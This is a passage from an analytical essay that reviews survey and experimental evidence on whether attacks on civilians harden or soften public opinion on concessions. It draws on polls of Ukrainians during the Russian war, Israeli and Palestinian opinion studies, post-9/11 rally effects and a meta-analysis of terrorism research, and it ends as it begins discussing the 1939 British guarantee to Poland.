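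The best evidence on concessions comes from a conjoint experiment that Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon ran with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022 (*At any cost*, 2024) and repeated with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025 (*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, 2026). Participants saw pairs of strategies that the government might follow and chose one from each. The researchers randomly varied the territory Ukraine would give up, whether it would end up fully independent, neutral or under a Russian-controlled government, the number of deaths, and the risk of a nuclear strike.

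| Effect on the chance that people choose a strategy | July 2022 | December 2024 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| It gives up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | −12 points |
| It leaves a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv | −36 points | about −31 points |

The expected harm from fighting mattered much less. In half of the later interviews, the researchers raised the maximum projected military deaths from 24,000 to 160,000 and the maximum nuclear risk from 15 to 45 percent, but the results hardly changed. Dill and colleagues call this categorical resistance, because people seem to ask whether an outcome is tolerable before they consider how much harm avoiding it would involve. When only one strategy in a pair meant a Russian-controlled government, over three-quarters of people rejected that strategy.

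Ukrainians distinguish sharply between a maximalist demand and a more limited one. Resistance to giving up the three territories fell by two-fifths in two and a half years, while resistance to a puppet government fell by about a seventh. The strategies also came with stated outcomes, such as a Russian withdrawal in exchange for neutrality. To the extent that people took these outcomes at face value, doubt that Russia would keep its word can't explain their opposition, and many apparently objected to the terms themselves.

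### Attacks on civilians, or the invasion itself

By July 2022 Ukrainians had lived through the invasion, the shelling of their cities and months of Russian statements about their history, so surveys after that date can't separate the effects of these events by timing. Dill and colleagues compared places instead and found no link between how much shelling a location had suffered since 2022 and how much its residents' attitudes to concessions had changed. People more affected by the war were less opposed to concessions, even when compared only with others who shared their mother tongue.

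If attacks on civilians were the main cause of hardening, the people closest to them should have hardened most. The finding has gaps. The researchers interviewed different people in each round, so they could not tell whether some hardened while their neighbours softened. A missile that hits Kharkiv may also harden people in Lviv who see the pictures, and comparing the two cities would miss this. Even so, nothing here suggests that bombardment hardened Ukrainians much more than the invasion already had.

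Distrust also has other sources. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Cebul and colleagues found that Americans were less likely to believe China's promises after a single episode of Chinese bad faith towards another country, and Ukrainians had experienced a broken promise themselves.

### What war-weariness does

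The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked about territorial concessions since 2022. Its results appear in Re: Russia (2024), Bukvy's *1 in 3 Ukrainians say they can accept territorial concessions*, Ukrinform's *Over half of Ukrainians stand firm against any territorial concessions*, *53% of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions*, and Pohorilov's *Most Ukrainians reject territorial concessions, 39% back freezing the front line* (2026).

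| Date | Open to some concessions (%) | Against any (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to autumn 2023 | 8–10 | over 80 |
| May 2024 | 32 | 55 |
| October 2024 | 32 | 58 |
| February 2025 | 39 | 50 |
| May–June 2025 | 38 | 52 |
| October 2025 | 38 | 54 |
| December 2025 | 33 | 53 |

Ukrainian opinion on concessions barely moved while Russia bombed cities and power stations for over a year and a half, but it shifted after Ukraine's summer offensive of 2023 failed. That fits Horowitz and Reiter's finding that the success of coercive bombing depended on the target's military weakness, not on how vulnerable its civilians were. Ukrainians seem to have become more willing to concede when they stopped expecting to win the land back. Even so, 88 percent were still confident of victory in late 2024, compared with 97 percent at the start of the invasion.

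The share of Ukrainians open to concessions stopped growing in 2025 and then slipped, although most of the people who left that group became undecided. If weariness simply wore resistance down, the share should have kept growing, because the strain was severe. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Ideas of Victory Diversify and Expand as Russia's War Drags On* cites a March 2026 survey in which 82 percent of Ukrainians had lost a friend or acquaintance and 33 percent a family member. Yet OSW reports that in January 2026, in bitter cold and under massive air attacks, nearly two-thirds were ready to endure the war for as long as necessary, a share that had been growing since late 2024.

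The surveys may overstate Ukraine's resolve. Russia Matters notes that many people who doubted its ability to resist have gone abroad, and that pollsters can't reach the occupied east. It adds that survey experiments suggest the resulting bias is unlikely to be very large.

The answers also depend heavily on which concession the pollsters describe. In the December 2025 poll, 39 percent would accept a frozen front line without recognising Russia's claims. According to RBC-Ukraine, 25 percent could accept formal recognition, and only 18 percent would hand over land that Ukraine still controlled. Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026) reported a poll in which 40 percent were willing to give up the Donbas, part of which Ukraine still held, in exchange for security guarantees. By March, bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with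 territorial concessions if framed positively* (2026) put support at 61 percent for a deal combining territorial concessions with security guarantees, reconstruction and European Union membership by 2027.

The jump from 18 to 40 percent is consistent with many people having refused because they feared Russia would take the land and attack again, since guarantees address that fear directly. But the two questions described the territory differently, so the guarantees may not explain the whole gap. The March offer is even harder to interpret because EU membership and reconstruction would be valuable even to people who fully trusted Russia. More than half of Ukrainians rejected giving up the Donbas even with guarantees, either because they doubted that any guarantor would fight for them or because they would not give up the land on any terms.

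## Israeli opinion before and after attacks

Abrahms had no poll from before the 1999 bombings in Russia on what Russians thought the Chechens wanted. Israeli pollsters have asked this kind of question for decades. *Israeli Public Opinion on National Security 2002* (Arian 2002) covers surveys in which pollsters asked Israeli Jews nearly every year from 1986 what the Arabs ultimately wanted. The pollsters later also asked whether Israel should trade land for peace or accept a Palestinian state, so we can see whether beliefs about Arab aims and support for concessions changed together. More recently, pollsters have asked Palestinians matching questions.

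Most of these questions concern the West Bank and the Gaza Strip, which Israel captured in 1967. Replacing Israel is a maximalist aim, while a Palestinian state confined to those territories is a limited one, at least for Israelis who think their country would be safe beside it. Palestinian organisations have pursued both, so an Israeli who suspects attackers of a maximalist aim may be right about some and wrong about others.

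### The first intifada

In December 1987 Palestinians in the occupied territories began the uprising known as the first intifada. Abrahms used it as his third case history because it was unusually restrained. Palestinians killed twenty Israeli civilians in just over three years, and only 15 percent of their demonstrations were violent. During the uprising the PLO recognised Israel within its pre-1967 borders and formally renounced terrorism.

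In a December 1990 poll by the Guttman Institute, an Israeli research organisation, 66 percent of Israelis thought the Palestinian uprising targeted Israel's existence, while 34 percent thought its purpose was to liberate the West Bank and Gaza. Eighty-five percent said it aimed to "cause damage and injury" and 15 percent said it aimed to express protest. Edy Kaufman, who analysed Israeli perceptions of the uprising, found that people who considered Palestinian methods mainly violent were more likely to think the Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel. This held whatever the respondents' political affiliation.

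Abrahms's theory predicts the link Kaufman found, but the causation could also run the other way. Someone who already believes that Palestinians want to destroy Israel will more readily see a crowd throwing stones as a violent mob. The answers to each question add up to 100 percent, so the poll apparently had no option for people who thought that Palestinians disagreed among themselves. The poll was also taken after the PLO had sided with Iraq following the invasion of Kuwait that August, which may have affected the answers.

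Israelis were suspicious before the intifada too. Arian writes that the very high levels of suspicion in 2002 resembled those of the mid and late 1980s, when the surveys first included questions about Arab aims. According to an earlier report in the same series, from the Israeli research institute INSS, the most common answer over the years was the most extreme one available, that the Arabs wanted to conquer Israel and destroy a large part of its Jewish population. The intifada may have confirmed this belief for many people, but it can't have created most of it.

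Israelis became more willing to make concessions during the uprising, which is a bigger problem for Abrahms's argument. In Arian's surveys, support for a Palestinian state rose from 21 percent in 1987 to 35 percent in 1993. Separate election surveys in 1988 and 1992 offered people the same three options for the territories, and the share who would return most of the land for a peace agreement rose from 40 to 50 percent.

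In September 1993 Israel signed the Oslo accords, which accepted the principle of trading land for peace. Abrahms attributes the decision to American pressure and to Israeli worries about ruling a growing Palestinian population. If he is right, the public's beliefs about Palestinian aims didn't stop a government that had other reasons to make a deal.

### Beliefs that changed before the violence

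The second intifada began in September 2000 and was far bloodier than the first, with suicide bombings in Israeli cities. When Arian's team interviewed people in early 2002, 92 percent worried that they or a relative would fall victim to an attack. Forty-two percent thought the Arabs wanted to conquer Israel and destroy much of its Jewish population, and another 26 percent thought they wanted to conquer it. The combined share was 68 percent, up from 47 percent in 1999.

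This looks like the inference Abrahms describes, but other answers had begun to change before the uprising.

| Israeli Jews who agree (%) | Early 1999 | Early 2000 | Spring 2001 | Early 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace treaties would end the conflict | 67 | 45 | 30 | 26 |
| Most Palestinians want peace | 64 | 52 | 46 | 37 |
| Israel should trade land for peace | 47 | 49 | 42 | 37 |

The interviews for 2000 ended in February, seven months before the second intifada. By then, belief that treaties would end the conflict had dropped by 22 points, more than half of its total fall, while willingness to trade land declined only in the surveys taken after the uprising began. The Camp David peace summit had failed in July 2000, so that later decline may not be due to violence alone.

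Beliefs about Arab aims also changed more than willingness to concede. Between 1999 and 2002, the share of respondents giving one of the two extreme answers rose 21 points, while full support for trading land fell 10 points. In 2002, 49 percent of Israeli Jews would still have accepted a Palestinian state as part of a peace agreement, more than twice the share in 1987. At least one in six must have supported such a state while believing that the Arabs wanted to conquer Israel or worse. Many may have wanted to separate from the Palestinians because they saw them as dangerous.

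### Attacks close to home

National polls can't show what opinion would have been without the attacks. In *Does Terrorism Work?*, Eric Gould and Esteban Klor (2010) tried to solve this problem by checking whether opinion changed differently in places that had suffered more deaths. They used surveys from before the six parliamentary elections between 1988 and 2006, with about 6,000 Jewish respondents in 18 subdistricts, and counted the civilians killed in each subdistrict in the year before each election.

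Their main model controls for nationwide changes from one election to the next, for lasting differences between subdistricts, and for respondents' age, education, religiosity and other characteristics. With T as the number of deaths per 1,000 residents, it estimates the effect on the share of people willing to give up territory as

3.65T − 34.7T².

The first term makes people more willing to concede as deaths increase, and the second eventually reverses this. For a few levels of violence, the formula gives:

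| Deaths per 100,000 residents in the past year | Change in willingness to give up territory |
|---|---|
| 2 | +5.9 points |
| 5.3 | +9.6 points |
| 8 | +7.0 points |
| 11 | −1.8 points |

Local attacks made people more willing to concede, but further deaths reduced this gain once the toll passed 5.3 per 100,000. Above 10.5 per 100,000, people were less willing to concede than if there had been no attacks. Of the 102 combinations of subdistrict and year, only Jerusalem in 2003 passed that second threshold. For the median respondent in 2003, the previous year's attacks raised the chance of supporting territorial concessions by 4.2 percentage points, while religious observance lowered it by about 22.

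This is the strongest evidence against Abrahms's argument, because it concerns attacks on civilians and the concession that many of the attackers demanded. Gould and Klor also found that the makeup of the local population did not change with the level of violence, so the effect is unlikely to come from frightened people moving away. Political opinion in a subdistrict did not predict later attacks there, which makes it less likely that armed groups chose places where opinion was already softening. The curve remained when the researchers left out Jerusalem and Tel Aviv.

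This finding depends on allowing for a curve, since a straight-line model found no significant effect. The estimated total effect was negative in only one of the 102 cases, but in seven, including Jerusalem and Tel Aviv in 2003, at the height of the second intifada, violence had passed the first threshold, so additional deaths were already making residents less willing to concede.

The curve resembles the one in the earlier worked example, and Gould and Klor explain it similarly, suggesting that people may at first concede to placate the attackers and later decide that they face extremists whom partial concessions won't satisfy. They did not test this by examining what respondents thought the attackers wanted. They found that attacks by the Islamist groups Hamas and Islamic Jihad had nearly the same effect as attacks in general. If Israelis had judged each group by its aims, Islamist attacks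 should have produced much less support for concessions, although people may often not have known which group was responsible.

### Why right-wing parties also gained votes

Gould and Klor found that local attacks also increased support for right-wing parties, which traditionally opposed giving up land. In his 2013 response to Krause, Abrahms cites such gains, including Likud's, as evidence that terrorism hardens the public.

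Gould and Klor reply that votes are a poor measure of opinion when the parties' positions are changing. In 1988 Likud's platform claimed Israeli sovereignty over the West Bank and Gaza and ruled out a Palestinian state. By 2009 the party said it was prepared to make territorial concessions for "a true and reliable peace agreement". A voter who favoured withdrawal therefore had much less reason to avoid Likud in 2009 than in 1988.

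Attacks also make security a more important issue, and voters tend to trust the right on security. On this account, someone could become both more willing to give up land and more likely to vote for a tough prime minister to negotiate the terms. The right gained support mostly among secular and highly educated voters, who usually lean left. Willingness to give up territory rose most among religious and less educated people, who usually lean right. A Likud-led government withdrew from Gaza in 2005, soon after the worst of the bombing.

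The explanation is plausible, but Gould and Klor don't show that attacks caused Likud to change its platform. A party can also drop an unpopular position for demographic or diplomatic reasons.

### What local comparisons miss

Gould and Klor's method removes any change that affects the whole country equally. Suppose a bombing in Haifa makes everyone in Israel 10 points less willing to concede, but also makes Haifa's residents 4 points more willing than they would otherwise be, because they want the attacks to stop. Haifa's residents end up 6 points less willing than before, but comparing them with people elsewhere would show a gain of 4 points. Israel is a small country with mostly national news media, so a nationwide effect like this is quite possible.

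The paper therefore gives good evidence that people close to attacks became more willing to concede than people farther away. Its conclusion that terrorism moved the whole Israeli political landscape to the left is much less well supported. In the election surveys, willingness to give up territory rose from 50 percent in 1999 to 55 percent in 2003, but the surveys had replaced a seven-point scale with four choices and no midpoint, which may explain the rise. In Arian's surveys, support for trading land fell by 10 points between 1999 and 2002. Support for a Palestinian state also fell in the election surveys, from 55 to 49 percent.

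Both findings could be true. The second intifada may have hardened Israeli opinion overall, but less among people living near the attacks. Ukrainians more affected by the war were likewise less opposed to concessions than others. Gould and Klor caution in the abstract of their published article that they did not assess whether terrorism works better than nonviolent methods.

### Two publics that fear genocide

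On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. Israel responded with a two-year war that killed more than 67,000 people in Gaza, according to its health ministry. *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), a July 2024 poll by PSR and Tel Aviv University, asked Israelis and Palestinians about the other side's aims on October 7 and in the war.

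| The other side's aim (%) | Israeli Jews on Palestinians | Palestinians on Israelis |
|---|---|---|
| To commit genocide | 66 | 61 |
| To conquer land and expel the people | 27 | 27 |
| To conquer land without expelling anyone | 4 | 8 |
| To defend itself and regain security | 3 | 2 |

So 93 percent of Israeli Jews and 88 percent of Palestinians attributed one of the two most extreme aims to the other side. A June 2016 joint poll, described by the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, found less extreme views among Israelis. Thirty-five percent of Israelis, and 40 percent of Israeli Jews, thought the Palestinians wanted to conquer Israel and destroy much of its Jewish population. Another 19 percent of Israelis thought the Palestinians wanted to take over the whole state. Among Palestinians, 54 percent thought Israel wanted to take all the land up to the Jordan River and expel the Palestinians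 there. Another 27 percent thought it wanted to annex the West Bank and deny Palestinians political rights.

The increase among Israelis is too large to dismiss, but the two polls used different questions. In 2016 respondents described the other side's long-term aspirations, and in 2024 they described its intentions in a particular attack and war. The 2024 answer choices also didn't include recovering only the territories Israel captured in 1967.

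In 2016 each public also described its own side's aims. Only 10 percent of Palestinians said that Palestinians aspired to conquer Israel and destroy much of its Jewish population, and only 12 percent of Israelis said that Israel aspired to annex the West Bank and expel the Palestinians. Many people were either misjudging the other side's aims or understating their own side's. An armed group or a government may also want more than its public does. Israelis who attribute a maximalist aim to Hamas have evidence besides the massacre, because Hamas's founding covenant claims all of historic Palestine. Palestinians also have evidence of maximalist Israeli aims besides the bombing of Gaza. In the 2024 poll, 42 percent of Israeli Jews supported annexing the West Bank without equal rights for Palestinians, and a third of Palestinians supported a single Palestinian state with limited rights for Jews.

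### Who hardened after October 7

The full report of the PSR and Tel Aviv University poll compares the results with earlier years.

| | September 2020 | December 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews who support two states (%) | 42 | 34 | 21 |
| Palestinians who support two states (%) | 43 | 33 | 40 |

Israeli support was already falling before the attack. If it had kept falling at the pace of 2020 to 2022, it would have reached about 28 percent by July 2024. The attack and the war may therefore account for about seven points of the fall, although the margin of error in each poll is over three points.

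Distrust is a poor explanation for the drop in Israeli support for two states. The share of Israeli Jews who said Palestinians were not trustworthy was already 85 percent in 2022 and was 86 percent in 2024, although mild distrust may have become much stronger without changing this figure. Among Palestinians, the share who considered Israeli Jews untrustworthy rose from 86 to 94 percent, yet support for two states also rose, so greater distrust does not always make people less willing to compromise.

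Another question comes closer to the second step of Abrahms's argument, that the target doubts concessions would end the violence. Fifty-two percent of Israeli Jews expected a two-state agreement to increase violence, and 19 percent expected it to reduce it. Among Palestinians, 42 percent expected less violence and 26 percent more. Many settlers and right-wing Israelis argue that the Oslo accords and the withdrawal from Gaza led directly to October 7. They base this view on what followed earlier concessions as well as on the attack itself.

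One weakness of these comparisons is that each poll interviews different people. A panel study, *Does war unify a divided country?* (Treger, Lavi and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by surveying the same 2,132 Israeli Jews in mid-2023 and mid-2024. Respondents on the centre-left moved to the right, and a consensus formed against peace negotiations. This is good evidence that individuals' views hardened, but the second survey took place months into the war, so the study can't separate the effects of the war from those of the attack.

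The same people's views on the government's plan to overhaul the courts, which had drawn huge protests in 2023, changed little. Hostility between supporters and opponents of the plan eased, but hostility between secular and ultra-Orthodox Jews rose sharply.

Even Israelis whose views had hardened would consider some agreements. PSR and Tel Aviv University described a detailed peace package, which 25 percent of Israeli Jews supported, and then asked whether particular additions would change people's minds. Support rose to 61 percent when both sides also had to combat incitement in their textbooks. Palestinian support rose from 34 to 54 percent when Palestinian labourers could work in Israel and Israeli factories could stay in Palestine. Respondents give up nothing by accepting a hypothetical offer, so real support would probably be lower. But these majorities are too large to consist only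 of the few people who thought the other side had moderate aims.

### Deals for the hostages

Israelis also supported a substantial concession to Hamas while Hamas still held hostages. In August 2025, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Even on the Right, Largest Share of Israelis Support Hostage Deal* (2025) found that about two-thirds of the public wanted Israel to accept a deal that would free all the hostages in exchange for ending the fighting and withdrawing fully from Gaza. Sixty-two percent of Jews and 81 percent of Arab citizens agreed. On the Jewish right, 47 percent were in favour and 44 percent against. Most people who had voted for Likud, Shas or United Torah Judaism, three parties of the governing coalition, also supported the deal.

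Few of these people can have concluded that Hamas had become moderate. More than a third of those who supported the cabinet's decision to expand the fighting in Gaza also supported the deal. They may have preferred to defeat Hamas but thought the hostages' lives mattered more. Exhaustion probably contributed too, since the share of Jews who thought society could bear the war for as long as necessary had fallen from almost 40 percent in March 2024 to 28 percent.

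A hostage deal also requires less trust than a peace agreement. Israel can see whether the hostages come home, and its army can return to Gaza if Hamas attacks again. A Palestinian state would be much harder to reverse, so Israelis would have to rely on promises about what its leaders would do for decades. Someone who thinks Hamas wants to destroy Israel can therefore consistently support the hostage deal and oppose the state.

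### Opinion in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the fighting had stopped, but Israeli opinion on a wider agreement had barely recovered. Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026) found that support among Jewish Israelis for negotiations with the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, rose from 26 percent in March to 29 percent in July. Only 12 percent expected negotiations to bring peace in the coming years, so at least 17 percent supported talks they did not expect to succeed. Annexation with limited rights for Palestinians was the most popular outcome at 33 percent, compared with 24 percent for two states. Among Arab citizens, 71 percent preferred two states.

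In a Pew poll reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Two-state solution support hits all-time low as Israeli trust collapses*, 21 percent of Israelis thought that Israel and a Palestinian state could coexist peacefully. Some opposition to a deal may have little to do with fear, however, because people who are content with the present situation have little reason to make concessions, whatever they think the other side wants. In a July survey by the Geneva Initiative (2026), a group that promotes a two-state agreement, 64 percent of Israelis said that maintaining the status quo with the Palestinians was good for Israel.

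PSR (2026) found in August that Palestinians increasingly doubted whether armed struggle had achieved meaningful results, and that their support for negotiations had risen notably. i24NEWS's *Poll* reports a survey by the Jerusalem Media and Communication Centre in which most Palestinians considered the October 7 attacks harmful to their national interests. In July 2024, about 80 percent had said that Palestinian suffering under the blockade of Gaza justified the attack. These answers are compatible, because people can think an attack was justified and still a disaster for their own side.

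Palestinians remain deeply sceptical of Israel's intentions. In April 2026, the Geneva Initiative's *Perceptions and Attitudes towards the Two State Solution* found that 66 percent of respondents in the West Bank and East Jerusalem would accept a negotiated state on the 1967 borders, but only 21 percent believed that Israelis would accept one. Few Israeli Jews favour two states, so this pessimism is fairly accurate and needn't come from a mistaken inference about the war.

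Most Palestinians also oppose disarming Hamas before Israel fully withdraws from Gaza. Whichever side acted first would have to trust the other to do its part. A recent proposal for carrying out President Trump's plan for Gaza would bring in a temporary Palestinian government and an international force before Hamas disarms, so that neither side has to rely entirely on the other's word.

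## Whether attacks unite the people attacked

Reichman University's *United in War, Divided over the Government* reports that Israelis did not fully rally behind Benjamin Netanyahu's government after the October 7 attack. A rally had seemed likely because the attack was sudden and humiliating, and opposition leaders supported the war that followed. Treger and colleagues, who surveyed Israelis before and after the attack, likewise found that respondents came to agree about peace talks without becoming generally united.

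The belief that attacks unite people comes largely from research on American presidents. In *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970), John Mueller used about 300 Gallup polls taken between 1945 and early 1969 to test how time in office, economic slumps, wars and major international events affected presidents' popularity. In a 1973 book, he described the events that rally the public behind a president as international, dramatic and sharply focused, with the president directly involved.

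Rallies could follow bad news as well as good. President Kennedy's approval peaked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, although Mueller thought this was partly because Kennedy had only just taken office. Mueller's list of rally events also included summit meetings with Soviet leaders and the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Richard Brody later found that summits were as likely to lower a president's approval as to raise it, but confirmed that sudden interventions and dramatic technological developments usually raised it.

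People can rally without inferring that an enemy wants to destroy them, so even a very large jump in a leader's approval after an attack is poor evidence for the first step of Abrahms's argument.

### The rally after September 11

The largest jump in presidential approval on record followed the September 11 attacks. Hetherington and Nelson (2003), in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*, report that President Bush's approval rose from 51 percent on September 10 to 86 percent on September 15, and reached 90 percent a week later. The previous record was an 18-point rise for his father at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. Most of the new supporters came from outside Bush's party. Between August and late September, approval rose from 28 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 91 percent among independents. Approval among Republicans could not rise much because it was already 89 percent.

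Bush's approval rating also stayed high for an unusually long time. According to Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002), it stayed within five points of its peak for 16 weeks and then fell about six points every three months. In September 2002, it was still 66 percent.

Other signs of unity faded faster. *Rally Effect of 9/11 Terrorist Attacks Virtually Gone* (Moore, 2002) found that approval of Congress rose from 42 to 84 percent but had fallen to 52 percent a year after the attacks. Trust in the government's handling of international problems rose 15 points and then fell 12. The share of Americans who identified with Bush's Republican Party was 32 percent both just before and just after the attacks.

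A January 2002 ABC News poll suggests that much of the new trust in government was confined to national security. When interviewers mentioned national security and the war on terrorism, 69 percent of people said they trusted the government always or most of the time, compared with 38 percent when interviewers mentioned the economy, health care and education.

### Patriotism or a silent opposition

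One explanation for rallies is that an attack strengthens national identity. People think of themselves as Americans first and Democrats or Republicans second, so they support the president as the most visible symbol of the country. Brody proposed another explanation, that opposition politicians say nothing critical in a crisis because they lack information and fear looking disloyal. Journalists then have little criticism to report, and the public concludes that the president must be doing well.

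Hetherington and Nelson think rallies begin because of patriotism and last because the opposition stays silent. They point out that politicians often keep quiet because the public has already rallied. When John Connally, a Republican presidential candidate, criticised President Carter the day after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the public reacted so angrily that he reversed himself and urged everyone to support the president. After September 11, Democrats supported Bush on terrorism but attacked his domestic policies through 2002, and his approval among Democrats fell to 45 percent by October.

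This reading is sensible, but it rests on a handful of incidents, and patriotism and silence may well reinforce each other. If Brody is even partly right, unity depends on how politicians respond to an attack as well as on the attack itself.

On March 11, 2004, three days before Spain's general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Millions of Spaniards of all parties marched together against terrorism. The conservative government blamed the Basque group ETA, and kept blaming it as evidence mounted that the bombers were jihadists. Critics accused the government of hiding the attack's possible link to the war in Iraq, which it had supported against the wishes of most Spaniards. The Socialists, who had trailed in most polls, won the election and withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq.

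In *Voting after the Bombings* (2011), José Montalvo compared the votes of people living in Spain with those of Spaniards abroad, who had voted before the attack. He concluded that the bombings changed the result. Voters may have wanted to leave Iraq to avoid further attacks, or to punish a government they thought had lied to them. The Socialists had promised before the bombings to withdraw from Iraq, so the new government was also keeping an election promise when it did. In any case, Spaniards could unite against the bombers and still turn against their own leaders.

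Rallies are usually weaker when people think their own government started the conflict, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. CISSM's *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (2026), a review of American polls, found that support for the war approached 50 percent in some polls and declined after the first week. Majorities thought diplomacy had not been exhausted.

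### What hundreds of studies found

September 11 is such an extreme case that it distorts the research as a whole. The broadest review, Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, is a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. It covers 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries.

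Godefroidt expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The averages were small:

| Attitude associated with terrorism | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Hostility to outside groups | 0.126 |
| Conservative shift, such as support for tougher security policies | 0.131 |
| Rally behind the nation and its leaders | 0.090 |

The first two correlations are equivalent to a shift from a neutral 50 to about 43 or 57 on a 100-point scale of warmth towards a group or party. The correlation for rallies is even smaller and accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in people's attitudes.

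The rally effect also comes mostly from the United States and September 11. Studies that explicitly referred to September 11 had an average rally correlation of 0.224, compared with 0.061 for the rest. The average was 0.155 in American studies, 0.053 in most other places and almost zero in Israel. Godefroidt also detected some publication bias in this part of the literature, so researchers may have been less likely to publish studies that found no rally. Only seven of the 326 studies took place outside the West and Israel, so we know very little about how most of the world reacts.

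The conservative shift is closer to hardening, because it includes support for military retaliation over conciliation. But it also includes attitudes to authority and civil liberties, which are weak evidence of whether someone would accept a particular deal. Godefroidt cites research suggesting that anger tends to increase support for military action, while fear tends to increase support for precautions.

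### Surveys interrupted by attacks

Nearly half of these studies compare different people at one point in time. People who worry more about terrorism hold tougher views, but the views may have come first. Researchers can get closer to cause and effect when an attack happens partway through a survey. Attackers don't time attacks around surveys, so people questioned just before an attack should resemble those questioned just after.

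Eight deadly jihadist attacks in Europe and Israel happened while the European Social Survey was conducting interviews. On average, trust in the police, courts, parliament and politicians did not clearly rise after the attacks. It rose after the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. After the 2011 bombing of a Moscow airport, Russians trusted the police and the legal system less, perhaps because they blamed them for failing to prevent the bombing.

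Falcó-Gimeno, Muñoz and Pannico (2025), in *Voters rally around the incumbent in the aftermath of terrorist attacks*, also used several interrupted surveys and did find a rally. The two results may be compatible, because someone can support the prime minister after an attack without trusting the courts more.

Single cases are easy to misread. Holman, Merolla and Zechmeister found that the British public did not rally around Prime Minister Theresa May after a suicide bomber attacked a Manchester concert in May 2017. They argued that people are less inclined to rally around female leaders. But after allowing for the earlier trend in May's ratings, the bombing had no clear effect on them in either direction. People also did not rally after major attacks in several African countries led by men.

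People don't seem to become numb to attacks, at least in Britain. Jihadists attacked people around London Bridge during the election campaigns of 2017 and 2019, when tens of thousands of voters were using an online tool that matched their views to the parties'. After both attacks, users identified more strongly as English or British and wanted stricter security and immigration policies. The second attack was smaller, but the effects were similar.

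People stay alarmed longer after attacks that do more harm. After three deadly attacks in Britain between 2005 and 2013, the share of people who thought the risk of terrorism was getting worse rose from about half to over three-quarters. The rise lasted at least four months after the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 people, but mostly faded within a month of the two smaller attacks. Foiled plots to attack aircraft also alarmed people, but the increase in the first week was about 40 percent smaller than after the deadly attacks, and it faded quickly.

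### Agreement about an enemy

In 2021, the political scientist Rachel Myrick found little support for the hope of many American commentators that a common enemy would reduce the hostility between Republicans and Democrats.

Myrick first looked at speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017 about thirty countries that had caused a security crisis for the United States. She trained a computer program to predict a speaker's party from the words used. If a crisis brought the parties together, their speeches should have become more alike and the program's predictions less accurate. She found some sign of this before 1940, but not in recent decades.

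She then compared Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president in 1,457 Gallup polls between 1953 and 2012. The gap narrowed slightly during crises, but half of that effect had disappeared by the next poll, typically a week or two later. Elections and polarisation in Congress explained much more of the gap than foreign threats did.

In an experiment with 2,500 Americans, Myrick also had some read intelligence warnings about China. The warnings did not make Republicans and Democrats dislike each other any less. The parties' views of China moved closer together when the warnings came from nonpartisan experts and further apart when they came from the Trump administration.

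But in a similar experiment in September 2023, with 3,335 Republicans and Democrats, warnings about China increased support for tougher policies by similar amounts in both parties, whether they came from Biden, Trump or nonpartisan experts. The source may have mattered less because most politicians in both parties already regarded China as a threat. People's feelings about the other party did not improve. A threat can evidently lead people who dislike each other to support the same policy, which may be enough for joint resistance.

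However, these experiments used written warnings, and most of the crises in Myrick's polls did no harm on American soil, though September 11 is among them. Her results are better evidence about the effects of rivalry and tension than about the effects of a devastating attack.

### People outside the new unity

An attack can also divide a country by turning the majority against people it associates with the attackers. In Godefroidt's review, the average correlation between terrorism and hostility was 0.153 for groups closely linked to the attackers, such as Muslims after an Islamist attack, and 0.087 for groups with no such link. The FBI recorded 481 anti-Muslim hate crimes in 2001, up from 28 in 2000, even though Americans were supposedly more united in 2001 than at any time in decades.

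Surveys can easily miss how attacks affect minorities. Of the 326 studies in the review, only 15 sampled members of a minority group. A poll of the majority may show growing national pride even when Muslims in the same town are wondering whether it's safe to go out.

Leaders can strengthen or weaken unity after an attack. After Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, the prime minister called for more democracy and openness. Dag Wollebæk and colleagues found that Norwegians' trust in one another and in institutions rose. But Breivik was a white Norwegian, so the majority had no obvious minority to blame. Leaders might have found the same message harder to convey if the killer had been an immigrant.

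### When rivals form an alliance

Rival states share no national identity, so research on voters is of little use in predicting whether they will join forces. Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), which drew mainly on Middle Eastern diplomacy between 1955 and 1979, argued that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which is often not the strongest one. In his account, a state looks more threatening when it has greater resources, is closer, has more offensive weapons, and seems to have aggressive intentions.

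This explains why most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War: although it was stronger than the Soviet Union, they feared it less. Walt also argued that if a state seems unalterably aggressive, its neighbours gain little by giving in or joining it, because they could be its next victims. Abrahms attributes the same doubt about assurances to the targets of terrorism, but here it pushes states into alliances.

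Testing which of the four factors matters is hard because conquest usually changes several at once. A state that seizes its neighbour appears more aggressive, and it also becomes stronger and closer to the next country. Some states also join an aggressor, hoping to share the gains, as Randall Schweller pointed out in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994).

### The British guarantee to Poland

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, a mostly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler had said it was his last territorial demand in Europe. On March 15, 1939, German troops occupied Prague. On March 31, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, promised to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence.

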